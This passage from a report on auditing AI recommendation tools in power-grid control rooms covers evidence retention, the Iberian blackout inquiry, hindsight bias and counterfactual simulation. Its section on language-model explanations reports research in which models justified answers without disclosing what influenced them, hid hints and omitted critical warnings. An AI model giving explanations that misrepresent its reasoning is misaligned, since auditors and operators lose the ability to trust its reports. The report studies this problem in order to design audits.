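In the overloaded-line example, an operator who followed the bad switching plan would have cut off 400 megawatts for three hours, a Category 2 event. Rejecting the plan and deliberately shedding 40 megawatts would have caused no qualifying event, even though the tool had the same fault. Companies may report such cases voluntarily, and NERC files them as Category 0. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) links to version 5.0 of the process, so the thresholds may have changed.

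The affected company does most of the analysis. It proposes a category for the event, tells its regional body and writes a brief report. Events in Category 3 and above need a fuller report covering the sequence of events, causes and corrective actions. The company may write this report too, alone or with others, and the regional body reviews it. According to MRO's *Event Analysis*, NERC and the regional body join the company in looking for the root cause of larger events.

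Taking part in the analysis is voluntary, but ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting* explains that NERC and the Department of Energy require notice of certain events within 24 hours, or by the end of the next business day if that is later. Regional bodies can send a formal notice to retain data for events in Category 3 and above. For events in lower categories, the parties may use a planning meeting, if they hold one, to discuss retaining data, but by then a control room may already have lost the inputs to an AI recommendation.

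FERC and NERC can run a joint inquiry after a major failure, as they did after the 2011 San Diego blackout. The government authorities and NERC's executives then agree on the team, its leader, the scope and the information they need, so the affected company no longer controls the analysis.

Europe's incident scale runs from 0 to 3, and a blackout is scale 3. An expert panel investigates incidents at scales 2 and 3, publishing the facts first and the causes and recommendations later. The factual report on the April 2025 blackout was legally due six months after the event, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Panels also investigate incidents short of a national blackout. In *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes a 17-member panel investigating an event that began with a broken wire.

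DSO Entity, which represents Europe's local distribution companies, objects that the scale understates some losses. Losing 9% of a transmission company's load could mean losing everything one distributor supplies. AI tools pose a more basic problem, because the American categories and the European scale both depend mainly on what happened on the grid, and a good operator can prevent a bad recommendation from having any effect there.

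### The Iberian inquiry

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher. The panel did not identify AI as a cause, but the blackout is the largest recent test of whether grid investigators can get evidence from companies that may be at fault.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's 49 members. Thirty came from national regulators and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, and the other 19 came from grid companies, regional centres and ENTSO-E's committees. Its two leaders worked for the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the blackout had not directly affected. Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, and its Portuguese and French counterparts had one seat each. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, had three. No member represented a generating company or a distributor,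 although the panel needed their data and examined their conduct.

The panel asked for that data partly through Red Eléctrica, itself a party to the event. Within a month, distributors and generators were reluctant to share data and were citing confidentiality, according to ENTSO-E's letter to the Spanish energy minister, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025). The panel had a legal mandate to investigate, but ENTSO-E still had to ask the minister for help getting the data, which it promised to keep confidential.

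The panel never got all the data. The final report, published on 20 March 2026, found that Portuguese and French data had arrived on time but data from third parties in Spain had been harder to collect, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the most damaging gap, which was that the panel could not identify why some generators tripped before the blackout, because fault recordings were missing. The owners all said they had no such recordings. An outsider can't easily tell whether a recording never existed or is being withheld, which is a good reason to make recording compulsory beforehand.

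The order of events was also hard to establish, because many happened close together and not all the data had accurate enough timestamps. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists 727 megawatts disconnecting at 12:33:16 and another 928 at 12:33:17, so a clock that was two seconds off could reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Some measuring equipment also failed when the power went out, according to S&P Global.

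The parties interpreted the event very differently. In June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) stressed that it had planned the day assuming every plant would meet its obligations. When the final report came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) said it had not failed and named two oscillations, incorrect disconnections and generators' poor voltage control as the root causes. The panel found fault with generators, but its diagram of causes also includes shunt reactors, voltage-lowering devices that staff had to connect manually. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

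Two large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a separate review by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) states that it does not assign blame, but most of its observations concern how the system was run. It reports that there were more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled than on any other day recorded in 2025. Each side's account emphasizes the other side's equipment or decisions. Both contain accurate facts, so an auditor should use both but look elsewhere for what they leave out.

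EPRI also found that no published report had documented which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. EPRI was working from the panel's factual report of October 2025, not the final one. Still, investigators can evidently write a detailed chronology of a blackout without recording what the operators' software was showing them.

### Learning and penalties

People tell investigators less when the same investigators can punish them. ENTSO-E states that its final report leaves the allocation of liability to national authorities. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reported that CNMC opened penalty proceedings against Red Eléctrica and owners of power plants four weeks after the report's publication. CNMC says the cases do not by themselves attribute the blackout to anyone, and they may last up to 18 months.

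CNMC tried to keep its roles apart. Its recommendations were advisory, and it used the penalty proceedings to deal with breaches, according to the record of a parliamentary hearing (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). Nobody has shown that it used the panel's confidential data to build a case. But a company deciding in 2025 whether to hand over an embarrassing recording would have noticed that the regulator with power to fine it also sat on the panel. CNMC was also reviewing what Red Eléctrica and the distributors would earn from their networks until 2031, according to Ara's *The CNMC warns that it may impose multimillion dollar fines*.

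The two kinds of inquiry need different powers. In an audit meant for learning, a company can require its staff, as part of their job, to hand over records and explain what they saw. In return, it should promise not to use their explanations for discipline, with the same exceptions as its rule against punishment. An inquiry that can end in a penalty should be able to compel documents and testimony, as FERC can by subpoena. The people it questions need to know the allegation, have a lawyer, and get a chance to reply.

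Logs, settings and recordings should be available to both inquiries, since a company that could shield them by placing them in a learning audit would place everything there. Explanations and draft conclusions should stay with the learning audit as far as the law allows. United States law allows little protection, because federal rules require grid companies to produce data on request and NERC may pass their event reports to government authorities. Aviation has a stronger rule that no part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Any protection a grid company promises binds only the company itself, and it should tell staff this before they speak.

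Separate inquiries cost more, may reach different conclusions, and may require staff to give the same account twice. This is a burden on a small control room, so the company should reserve separate inquiries for serious events and handle most near misses with a short technical review.

### Who should not lead

None of the tool's owner, its vendor or the manager who approved it should lead the audit. The owner would be judging their own work. The vendor may have sold the same product to other utilities, and a finding against it in one control room could affect all of those contracts. The manager's reputation is tied to the tool, and they may have sent some of the messages the auditors need to read.

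All three know things the auditors need. The safety board is again a workable model. Manufacturers and airlines supply specialists to help establish the facts, and the board's staff do the analysis without them. A vendor's engineer could likewise explain in writing what a setting does, so that someone else can check the answer. The Iberian panel was less strict, because affected grid companies kept their seats until the final report. NERC's process is weaker still on this point, because the affected company usually writes the first account.

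For a serious event, an engineer from another utility could lead the audit and report to the board. Utilities that audit each other may go easy, expecting the same in return, so a group of five or six should rotate the job. For a sampled recommendation, an engineer from another department is enough.

### Evidence to save at once

| Evidence | What auditors use it for | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
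| Model version and settings | Finding out whether an update preceded the fault, and running the same tool again | At the next update, or when the vendor withdraws the version |
| Input snapshot | Seeing which measurements and breaker positions the tool relied on | At the next run, often within minutes |
| Full output, with stated confidence | Comparing the advice with options the tool ranked lower, and seeing whether it signalled doubt | When the window closes, if the tool stores only the chosen option |
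| The operator's screen | Establishing what was visible, and what sat behind another window | At the next refresh, within seconds |
| Clicks and timings | Measuring how long the operator had, and what they opened before deciding | After days or weeks, when new entries overwrite the log |
| Voice recordings | Establishing what crews and neighbours reported, and when | After 90 days, the minimum under NERC's transmission operations standard |
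| Staffing | Showing who was at which desk, for how long, and with what other work | The rota survives, but people forget swaps and breaks within days |
| Managers' messages | Showing instructions or targets that made one choice costlier | After weeks if the chat system deletes them, or at any time on a private phone |

Apart from the 90 days, these times are estimates that each company should replace with its own.

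The proposed limits for answering a fault report and settling an appeal add up to 50 business days, or 70 calendar days. The company may lawfully erase the recording of the telephone call at issue after 90 days. If an audit begins only after the appeal, its leader could have only 20 days to find out that the recording matters.

A halt or a rejected recommendation should therefore trigger an automatic copy of everything in the first five rows, covering the previous two hours. Accepted recommendations need to be copied too, or the random sample will consist of decisions without inputs. Storage is rarely a good reason not to keep these copies. If each one takes 50 megabytes, 20 recommendations a day fill about 365 gigabytes a year. The duty engineer can suspend the deletion of recordings, rotas and messages by sending a one-line hold notice.

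NERC's *Reference Guideline for Category 1h Events*, a checklist for reports on lost monitoring or control, starts with the initiating, contributing and root causes. To tell these apart in a software failure, auditors need records of versions, changes and data. In NERC's published cases, such records would show the model update that corrupted instructions to power plants, the modified line of code that stopped a task at two control centres, and when measurements stopped updating.

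The clocks used for the records also have to match. In the overloaded-line example, suppose the voice recorder's clock runs 90 seconds behind the tool's. If an operator accepted the plan 60 seconds before the crew called, the records would show the acceptance 30 seconds after the call. A company should check these clocks against each other every month and put the recorders on backup power.

Access to saved evidence needs to be restricted. Audio of control-room calls from the day of the Iberian blackout has circulated in public, according to a speaker at a parliamentary inquiry in Spain's Congreso de los Diputados. Operators who expect to hear their voices on the news will say less on a recorded line and share fewer of the doubts that auditors most want to hear.

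### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a grid tool could probably comply without saving a full input snapshot or the operator's screen. A company that protects operators for twelve months should keep the logs for at least that long.

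Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the developer may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A well-meant fix can destroy the only copy of the faulty system, so an auditor should want that rule in every vendor contract.

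The article has gaps. A malfunction counts as an incident only if it leads to harm, so a bad recommendation that an operator rejects does not count. Lawyers could dispute whether a blackout that ends the same day is "irreversible". And developers already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report much less under this law.

Under the timetable negotiators agreed in May 2026, the logging duties will apply to grid tools from 2 December 2027. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter, so Article 73 probably has no practical effect on grid tools before 2 December 2027.

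### Inventories in New York and Connecticut

Auditors also need to know which tools a company had before anything went wrong. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, starting within 60 days. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the commission wants to know which types of AI utilities use, such as machine learning or generative AI, and how they use them. Officials named misconfigured models and fabricated information among the risks.

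An auditor could compare two successive reports to see roughly when a tool was introduced. If a tool involved in an event appears in neither report, the auditor could ask why. The reports won't show what a tool recommended on a given night. They also may not cover the most important control room, because the order applies to utilities and a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's high-voltage grid.

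A proposed inquiry in Connecticut would give auditors more information, if the regulator accepts it. The state's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for the inquiry in October 2026. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use, and the outside vendors. If a utility told the regulator that operators review every recommendation, auditors could test that claim against the operators' clicks and timings.

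## Judging the system's recommendation after the event

Once the company has saved the evidence, auditors can work out whether the tool's recommendation was sound. They need to answer five questions in order, because an early answer changes what the later ones mean. For example, a tool that calculated correctly from a wrong breaker position needs a different repair from one that miscalculated from the right position.

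| Question | Method | What an unfavourable answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Were the inputs correct? | Compare the saved inputs with records from other sources | The data feed needs repair, and perhaps the tool's checks on its data |
| Did the system compute as designed? | Run the saved version again on the saved inputs | A software fault, an unrecorded update or unstable output, which may affect other recommendations too |
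| Was the recommendation reasonable on what could be known then? | Ask reviewers who don't know the outcome | The tool's design, training or access to information is at fault, even if no harm followed |
| Was it presented so that an operator could judge it? | Give other operators the same screen and the same time | The display is at fault, and blaming the operator would be unfair |
| What would the grid have done under the alternatives? | Simulate each alternative | A better action was available, though perhaps nobody could have known it |

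No grid company, regulator or laboratory appears to have published an audit of this kind for an AI recommendation. Swissgrid's operators check and categorise their autopilot's results but don't seem to have released them. The methods described here come from work on conventional grid software, psychology, medicine and language models. Nobody has yet shown how well these methods work together in a control room.

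### Were the inputs correct?

Like operators during a dispute, auditors need a source that doesn't share the tool's data feed, such as a crew's switching log or a neighbouring company's meter. They should compare that source with the values the tool received at the time. Some databases later replace late or missing readings with corrected ones, so an auditor who checks only the archive may find nothing wrong.

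Auditors can also check the system's data against simple physics. If meters show 540 megawatts entering a substation and 450 leaving, and no customers draw power there, at least one reading is wrong or a line is missing from the records. A breaker that the model shows as closed but that carries no current is also worth checking.

When auditors find a wrong input, they should correct it and run the tool again. If the recommendation stays the same, the error didn't cause the bad advice. If the recommendation changes, the company should repair the data feed and then ask whether the tool could have caught the error itself.

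### Did the system compute as designed?

Replay means running the same version of a system again on the saved inputs. With a conventional optimiser, one or two replays are usually enough because the same inputs should give the same answer. If the answers differ, auditors should look for an unrecorded update, a changed setting or an input that wasn't saved.

Tools built on language models are harder to replay. These models write by repeatedly choosing a next word, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the model should always take the most probable word, its answers can vary. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

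The variation comes mainly from how servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. This slightly alters the rounding, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Fixing the seed, the starting number for the model's random choices, doesn't prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the deliberate randomness.

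*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly matters for words the model gives a probability near 0 or 1, but matters a good deal for words between 0.2 and 0.8. An unstable recommendation may therefore mean that the model came close to recommending something else.

Auditors should replay such a tool many times and count how often it repeats the recommendation. They need to decide beforehand what counts as a repeat. Two answers that open the same breaker are the same recommendation, however different the wording. Suppose 14 of 20 replays repeat it, a rate of 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a rate, is

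[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where r is the rate, n is the number of replays, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or roughly 48% to 86%. The true rate could be close to a coin toss or fairly high. If 140 of 200 replays repeated the recommendation, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

Even at the top of the range, the operator saw one of several answers the tool might have given to the same inputs. A company that bought the tool for consistent advice should treat this inconsistency as a fault, whether or not the recommendation was right. Auditors should also read the six answers that differed. Running the tool three times on the night would have taken little effort and, if all six of those answers recommended shedding load, would have had about a 63% chance of warning the operator through at least one disagreement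 (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³).

Replaying an event after the model has been updated can show whether the fault exists now, but not whether it existed at the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may change a model without changing its name, and notes that OpenAI supplies a fingerprint that helps users to track changes. If the fingerprint has changed since the event, the replay tests a different system. If none of 20 replays repeats the recommendation, the replayed system probably makes it less than 17% of the time, and something in the system or its inputs has most likely changed.

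Companies can avoid much of this trouble by buying a system that gives identical answers whatever else the server is doing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab achieved this over 1,000 runs of a small model, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput. *GYROval* puts the loss from one method at roughly 33%. Either loss could be too great for a service with millions of users but bearable for a control room that needs 20 recommendations a day. The company would probably have to run the model on its own servers, since *GYROval* found that hosted services don't currently guarantee identical answers. Identical answers make an audit easier, but a tool can still repeat a wrong recommendation every time.

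### Was it reasonable on what could be known then?

Reviewers who know that a blackout followed a recommendation may think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short descriptions of real events, each with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Others made the same estimates after reading that one of the four had occurred. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

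The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as though they didn't know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which evidence seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. An auditor who knows about a blackout may likewise focus on one stale measurement among hundreds of ordinary readings.

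The usual size of this hindsight bias is uncertain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

The evidence is more consistent for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to carry out heart surgery with an 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Over seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average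 of 0.70.

That sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the surgery case with 692 people and found a larger gap (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Among the 44 participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, those who read about a success still gave higher ratings.

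Experts also judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthesiologists review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case, the researchers also wrote a version with the same care but a different degree of harm. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points.

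Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested how people read incident investigations, a task closer to an auditor's work. Their 212 participants read the findings of three hospital investigations and chose recommendations to prevent a recurrence. They chose 42 punitive recommendations when the patient came to little or no harm and 67 when the patient died, although the staff had done the same things. Average ratings of staff responsibility rose only from 2.99 to 3.25 out of 5. People with expertise in patient safety showed less bias, but 24% of them still chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 15% after little or no harm.

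Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. But once auditors have records of the inputs, the screen and the telephone calls, they learn much less from a blackout about whether the advice was reasonable.

#### Reviewers who don't know the outcome

The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers judge the recommendation before they learn what happened. This works only if the case file doesn't reveal the outcome. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, which concerns medical trials, warns that a summary can carry its writer's bias even if the people who assess it don't know which treatment the patient received. A computer should therefore assemble the file from raw records and include nothing recorded after the decision. Someone who doesn't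 know the outcome should check the file for hints, such as a file name containing the word "blackout".

If every case sent to the reviewers ended badly, they will guess that each new case did too, so the company should mix in cases from ordinary nights. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a related method in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, in which groups of doctors discussed one real case with three different endings, one of them uneventful. Grid reviewers could do the same in training to see how much an ending changes their own judgement.

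Everyone in the industry will know about a large blackout, so blind review works best for near misses and smaller events. For a famous event, the better safeguard is to compare it with similar uneventful cases. Suppose a line's measurements were ten minutes old when the tool gave its advice. Afterwards, that delay looks like an obvious warning. But if auditors find equally old measurements on 12 of 40 uneventful nights, operators had often seen such delays without harm. The delay still needs fixing, but reviewers shouldn't expect the operator to have recognised it as a warning.

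#### Conditions outside the training data

A recommendation is harder to defend if the tool was never trained on comparable conditions. RAND warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in an emergency that is poorly represented in its training data. Auditors should ask the vendor for the range of each input in those data and also check combinations of inputs, since values that are ordinary individually can form an unusual combination.

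Suppose the flows on two parallel lines usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If *a* and *b* measure how far each flow is from its average, in standard deviations, the distance of the combination from normal is

D² = (a² − 2 × 0.8ab + b²) / (1 − 0.8²).

When both flows are two standard deviations above average, D² is 4.4, which is unremarkable. It rises to 40 when one flow is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, a combination that would almost never appear in the training data. An unrecorded open breaker might produce roughly this combination.

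A large distance means that the tool's past record is weak evidence about this case. The advice may still have been good, since a tool that calculates flows from physical laws may work well in new conditions. If the tool didn't indicate that the conditions were unfamiliar, the company should add a warning for such cases.

### Could an operator have judged it?

Operators may be unable to assess even a sound recommendation in the time available. The best way to test this is to give five or six operators who don't know the event the same screen, telephone calls and time that the original operator had. If most of them miss the conflict between a crew's report and the tool's assumptions, the display has failed. That result is not evidence against an operator who did notice the conflict, because the exercise tests only the display.

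#### Stated confidence

If the screen showed a confidence figure, auditors can compare it with how often earlier recommendations at that confidence proved sound. Suppose the tool gave 90% confidence to 200 earlier recommendations and 150 of them, or 75%, proved sound. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the figure was too high and encouraged operators to trust the tool too much. A single wrong recommendation at 90% confidence doesn't show that the figure was too high, because one in ten should be wrong even when the figure is accurate.

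When auditors measure how often the tool is right, they have to include recommendations that operators rejected, which they can assess by simulation. Otherwise they leave out the errors that operators caught. Auditors should also check unusual conditions separately. A tool that is right in 98% of 950 ordinary cases and 60% of 50 storm cases is right about 96% of the time overall. A displayed confidence of 96% would be accurate on average but dangerously high in a storm.

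#### Explanations from language models

A language model can also write out its reasons, but these give auditors only weak evidence of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their explanations and instead justified whatever answer they had reached. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes similar results when researchers slipped the correct answer into the question. Models often invented a derivation and didn't mention the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also reports evidence that models systematically leave out what influenced them.

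*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this judgement is too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is plausible, since any short explanation leaves things out. But an auditor needs to know whether a wrong breaker position caused the recommendation, and can't tell from an explanation that might have omitted it.

Changing the input and running the tool again gives much better evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a model that misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. They automated such investigations at a cost of roughly $1 to $2 each. Their system's explanations were often compelling, but the researchers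 expected many to be partly wrong, so they relied only on the measured effect of each change.

They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another AI predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour, although such tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. An auditor shouldn't accept a vendor's reading of the model's internal activity in place of an experiment.

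In the overloaded-line example, auditors could change breaker 12 from closed to open in the saved inputs. If the tool recommended the switching in 21 of 30 runs before the change and 2 of 30 after it, the breaker position drove the advice, regardless of the written explanation. Auditors should change one input at a time so they know which change mattered.

#### Warnings the tool left out

The wording of a tool's task can also suppress a warning. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening sign. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening sign almost every time. When Shin asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. The effect was weaker in driving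 scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

Newer models may do better, so auditors have to test the tool the operator used. They can replay the event with an open request, such as "List anything in these data that could make switching unsafe." If the tool then reports that breaker 12's status is six hours old, it could have warned the operator but didn't because its original task was too narrow. One remedy is to have a second model review the same data with an open question. In Shin's test of 24 scenarios, this recovered every omitted finding.

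### What would the grid have done?

A counterfactual study simulates what the grid would have done if the operator had acted differently. Its core is a power-flow calculation, which takes the network's layout, generation and demand and works out the flow on every line. In a common simplified version, the flow from point *i* to point *j* is

fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θ is the voltage angle at each point, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The computer finds the angles at which the flow out of every point equals the generation there minus the demand.

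Auditors start from the saved state of the grid, correct any inputs they have shown to be wrong, and simulate what happened. If the simulated flows don't match the measured ones, the model isn't ready to predict anything else. Once they match, auditors return to the moment of the decision and simulate each realistic alternative, including doing nothing.

Suppose the switching recommended for the overloaded line would have moved 150 megawatts to two other routes. With breaker 12 closed, the first route takes 90 megawatts, and the flow on the second rises from 310 to 370. With breaker 12 open, the second route takes all 150, which raises its flow to 460. Its protection disconnects it at 450, and customers using 400 megawatts lose power.

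The margin is only about 2%, so the result depends on small errors. If the actual flow was 3% lower than the model calculated, the route would have carried 446 megawatts and stayed in service. Auditors should repeat the study many times, varying flows and demand within the meters' normal errors. If the route disconnects in 70 of 100 versions, an open breaker would have caused an average loss of 840 megawatt-hours (MWh) instead of 1,200. Shedding load, at a loss of 40 MWh, would then have been better if the chance of an open breaker exceeded 4.8%. The crew's call had raised that chance to about 9%, so shedding would still have been the better choice.

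If the route disconnects in only 30 versions, the average loss falls to 360 MWh and the threshold rises to 11%. Following the advice would then have been slightly better. The company should use this result to improve its rule for such disputes, but shouldn't hold the result against an operator who had 15 minutes and no such study.

Some assumptions are harder to test than meter errors. The simplified equation ignores voltage, so it can't reproduce a voltage-driven event like the Iberian blackout. A more detailed simulation can, but it needs each generator's protection settings. Because fault recordings are missing, auditors would have to guess how some generators would have behaved under a different decision. They would also have to assume what operators would have done next and how quickly power would have returned.

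Each party can choose assumptions that favour its own case. Auditors should write down their assumptions before they see any results, then have a second team vary them. If plausible assumptions lead to opposite conclusions, the auditors should report that nobody knows which action would have been better.

### When several tools give advice at once

A recommendation can be sound by itself and harmful in combination with another. Suppose two control rooms use AI tools, and each tool recommends sending an extra 60 megawatts over the same line, which has room for 100. Either action would be safe alone, but together they would overload the line by 20 megawatts. An auditor who studies only one control room will find nothing wrong with its tool. The counterfactual study therefore needs four versions: neither action, each one alone, and both.

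Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, explored such effects in the RAND simulations in which the grid's performance slipped as more operators used AI. The operators in this model are power generators and companies that manage groups of customers, not control-room staff. At each step, the model selects one operator at random and usually lets it change how much power it produces or consumes. The operator chooses action *a* with probability

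Pr(a) = exp[T × u(a)] / Σ exp[T × u(a′)]

where u is the operator's payoff, the sum runs over all the actions open to it, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Payoffs fall when production and consumption don't match. Poor choices are unlikely but possible.

Operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI operators, the grid's overall performance rose slowly and then held steady. With many, it rose faster, but in more of the runs it later fell towards a much worse level.

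The slide began when an AI operator happened to make a large, poor choice. The next operators often couldn't offset it because they were of the wrong type, had too few options or made mistakes of their own. In the model, operators without AI couldn't make large enough changes. RAND's public summary says that they struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model doesn't represent understanding.

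When the researchers limited the AI operators to nearby actions as well, performance became stable again, but at a level much further below the maximum than with only a few unrestricted AI operators. Performance didn't decline similarly when AI operators decided faster, communicated more reliably or had a better chance of picking the best action.

This is weak evidence about real grids. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model it builds on. They suggest that a central authority able to direct several operators at once might recover the lost performance, but the model doesn't include one. Real grids have reliability coordinators for that purpose. A coordinator is also the natural body to keep a shared record of AI-driven actions, since an auditor in one company can't simulate a neighbour's action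 without knowing it happened.

### Four combinations of advice and response

After working through these questions, auditors can classify the advice as sound or unsound and record whether the operator followed or overrode it. Advice is sound if the recommended action was the better choice given everything the control room could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome.

In the overloaded-line example, the recommendation is sound if the crew has not called, because following it loses far less energy on average than shedding load. Once the crew has called, the same recommendation is unsound, because the 9% chance that breaker 12 is open raises the average loss from following it to about 107 MWh, compared with 40 MWh from shedding load.

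| Advice | Operator's response | Situation | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Followed | No call from a crew | The switching works, but about once in 500 times customers using 400 megawatts lose power |
| Sound | Overridden | No call, but the operator distrusts the tool | Customers lose 40 MWh, needlessly in 499 cases out of 500 |
| Unsound | Followed | A crew has reported breaker 12 open | The switching works about ten times in eleven |
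| Unsound | Overridden | A crew has reported breaker 12 open | Customers lose 40 MWh, needlessly about ten times in eleven |

An auditor who judged by outcomes would approve about ten of every eleven operators who followed the unsound advice and criticise about ten of every eleven who were right to override it. The company would then teach its staff to ignore crews' reports, and would discover the mistake only when breaker 12 really was open.

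Each combination calls for a different response. When sound advice fails, the company should find out why the model had the wrong breaker position, but neither the operator's judgement nor the tool's calculation needs correcting. When an operator overrides sound advice, the auditors should ask why. If the operator knew something that nobody had recorded, the classification is wrong. If the operator generally distrusted the tool, the company should look at what caused the distrust, such as earlier false alarms, and offer training.

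Following unsound advice is a near miss even if the switching works. Auditors should check whether the crew's call reached the person who accepted the recommendation, and whether the screen showed which breakers the tool assumed were closed. An operator who overrode the advice deserves credit even if the crew was in fact at breaker 21. The tool may have calculated perfectly in that case too. If the tool had no way to enter what the crew had said, the company should add one.

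## Examining the pressure on operators and managers

When an operator has followed unsound advice, the auditor still has to find out why. The operator may have misjudged the risk, or may have known that the company would make a refusal unpleasant. Institutional pressure means incentives, instructions and expectations that make one choice more difficult for an employee than safety alone would. It is much harder to show that pressure influenced the decision than to assume it did, because every control room has budgets, targets and managers.

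To show that pressure influenced a decision, an auditor has to establish that the source of the pressure existed before the decision, reached the person who decided and favoured the choice they made, and that people chose differently when the pressure was weaker or absent. For example, a manager's message asking for a higher acceptance rate does not explain an operator's decision if the manager sent it the day after the event or the operator never heard of it. If operators checked doubtful advice just as often before the message as after it, the message probably made no difference.

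### Sources and innocent explanations

| Source of pressure | What would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Market cost | Reports that charge extra power purchases to a shift, or bonuses tied to them | The operator weighed a cost that customers would really have paid |
| Outage targets | Bonus rules, and memos about minutes of lost supply per customer | The operator sincerely expected the line to hold without load shedding |
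| Staffing | Rotas, overtime records, vacancies, and alarms per person in that hour | Somebody fell ill, but the workload was no higher than usual |
| Targets for accepting recommendations | Dashboards, managers' objectives, and acceptance rates before and after the target | The tool improved and deserved more acceptance |
| Savings promised at purchase | The business case, board papers, and later reports on savings achieved | The forecast allowed for overrides, or nobody in the control room knew of it |
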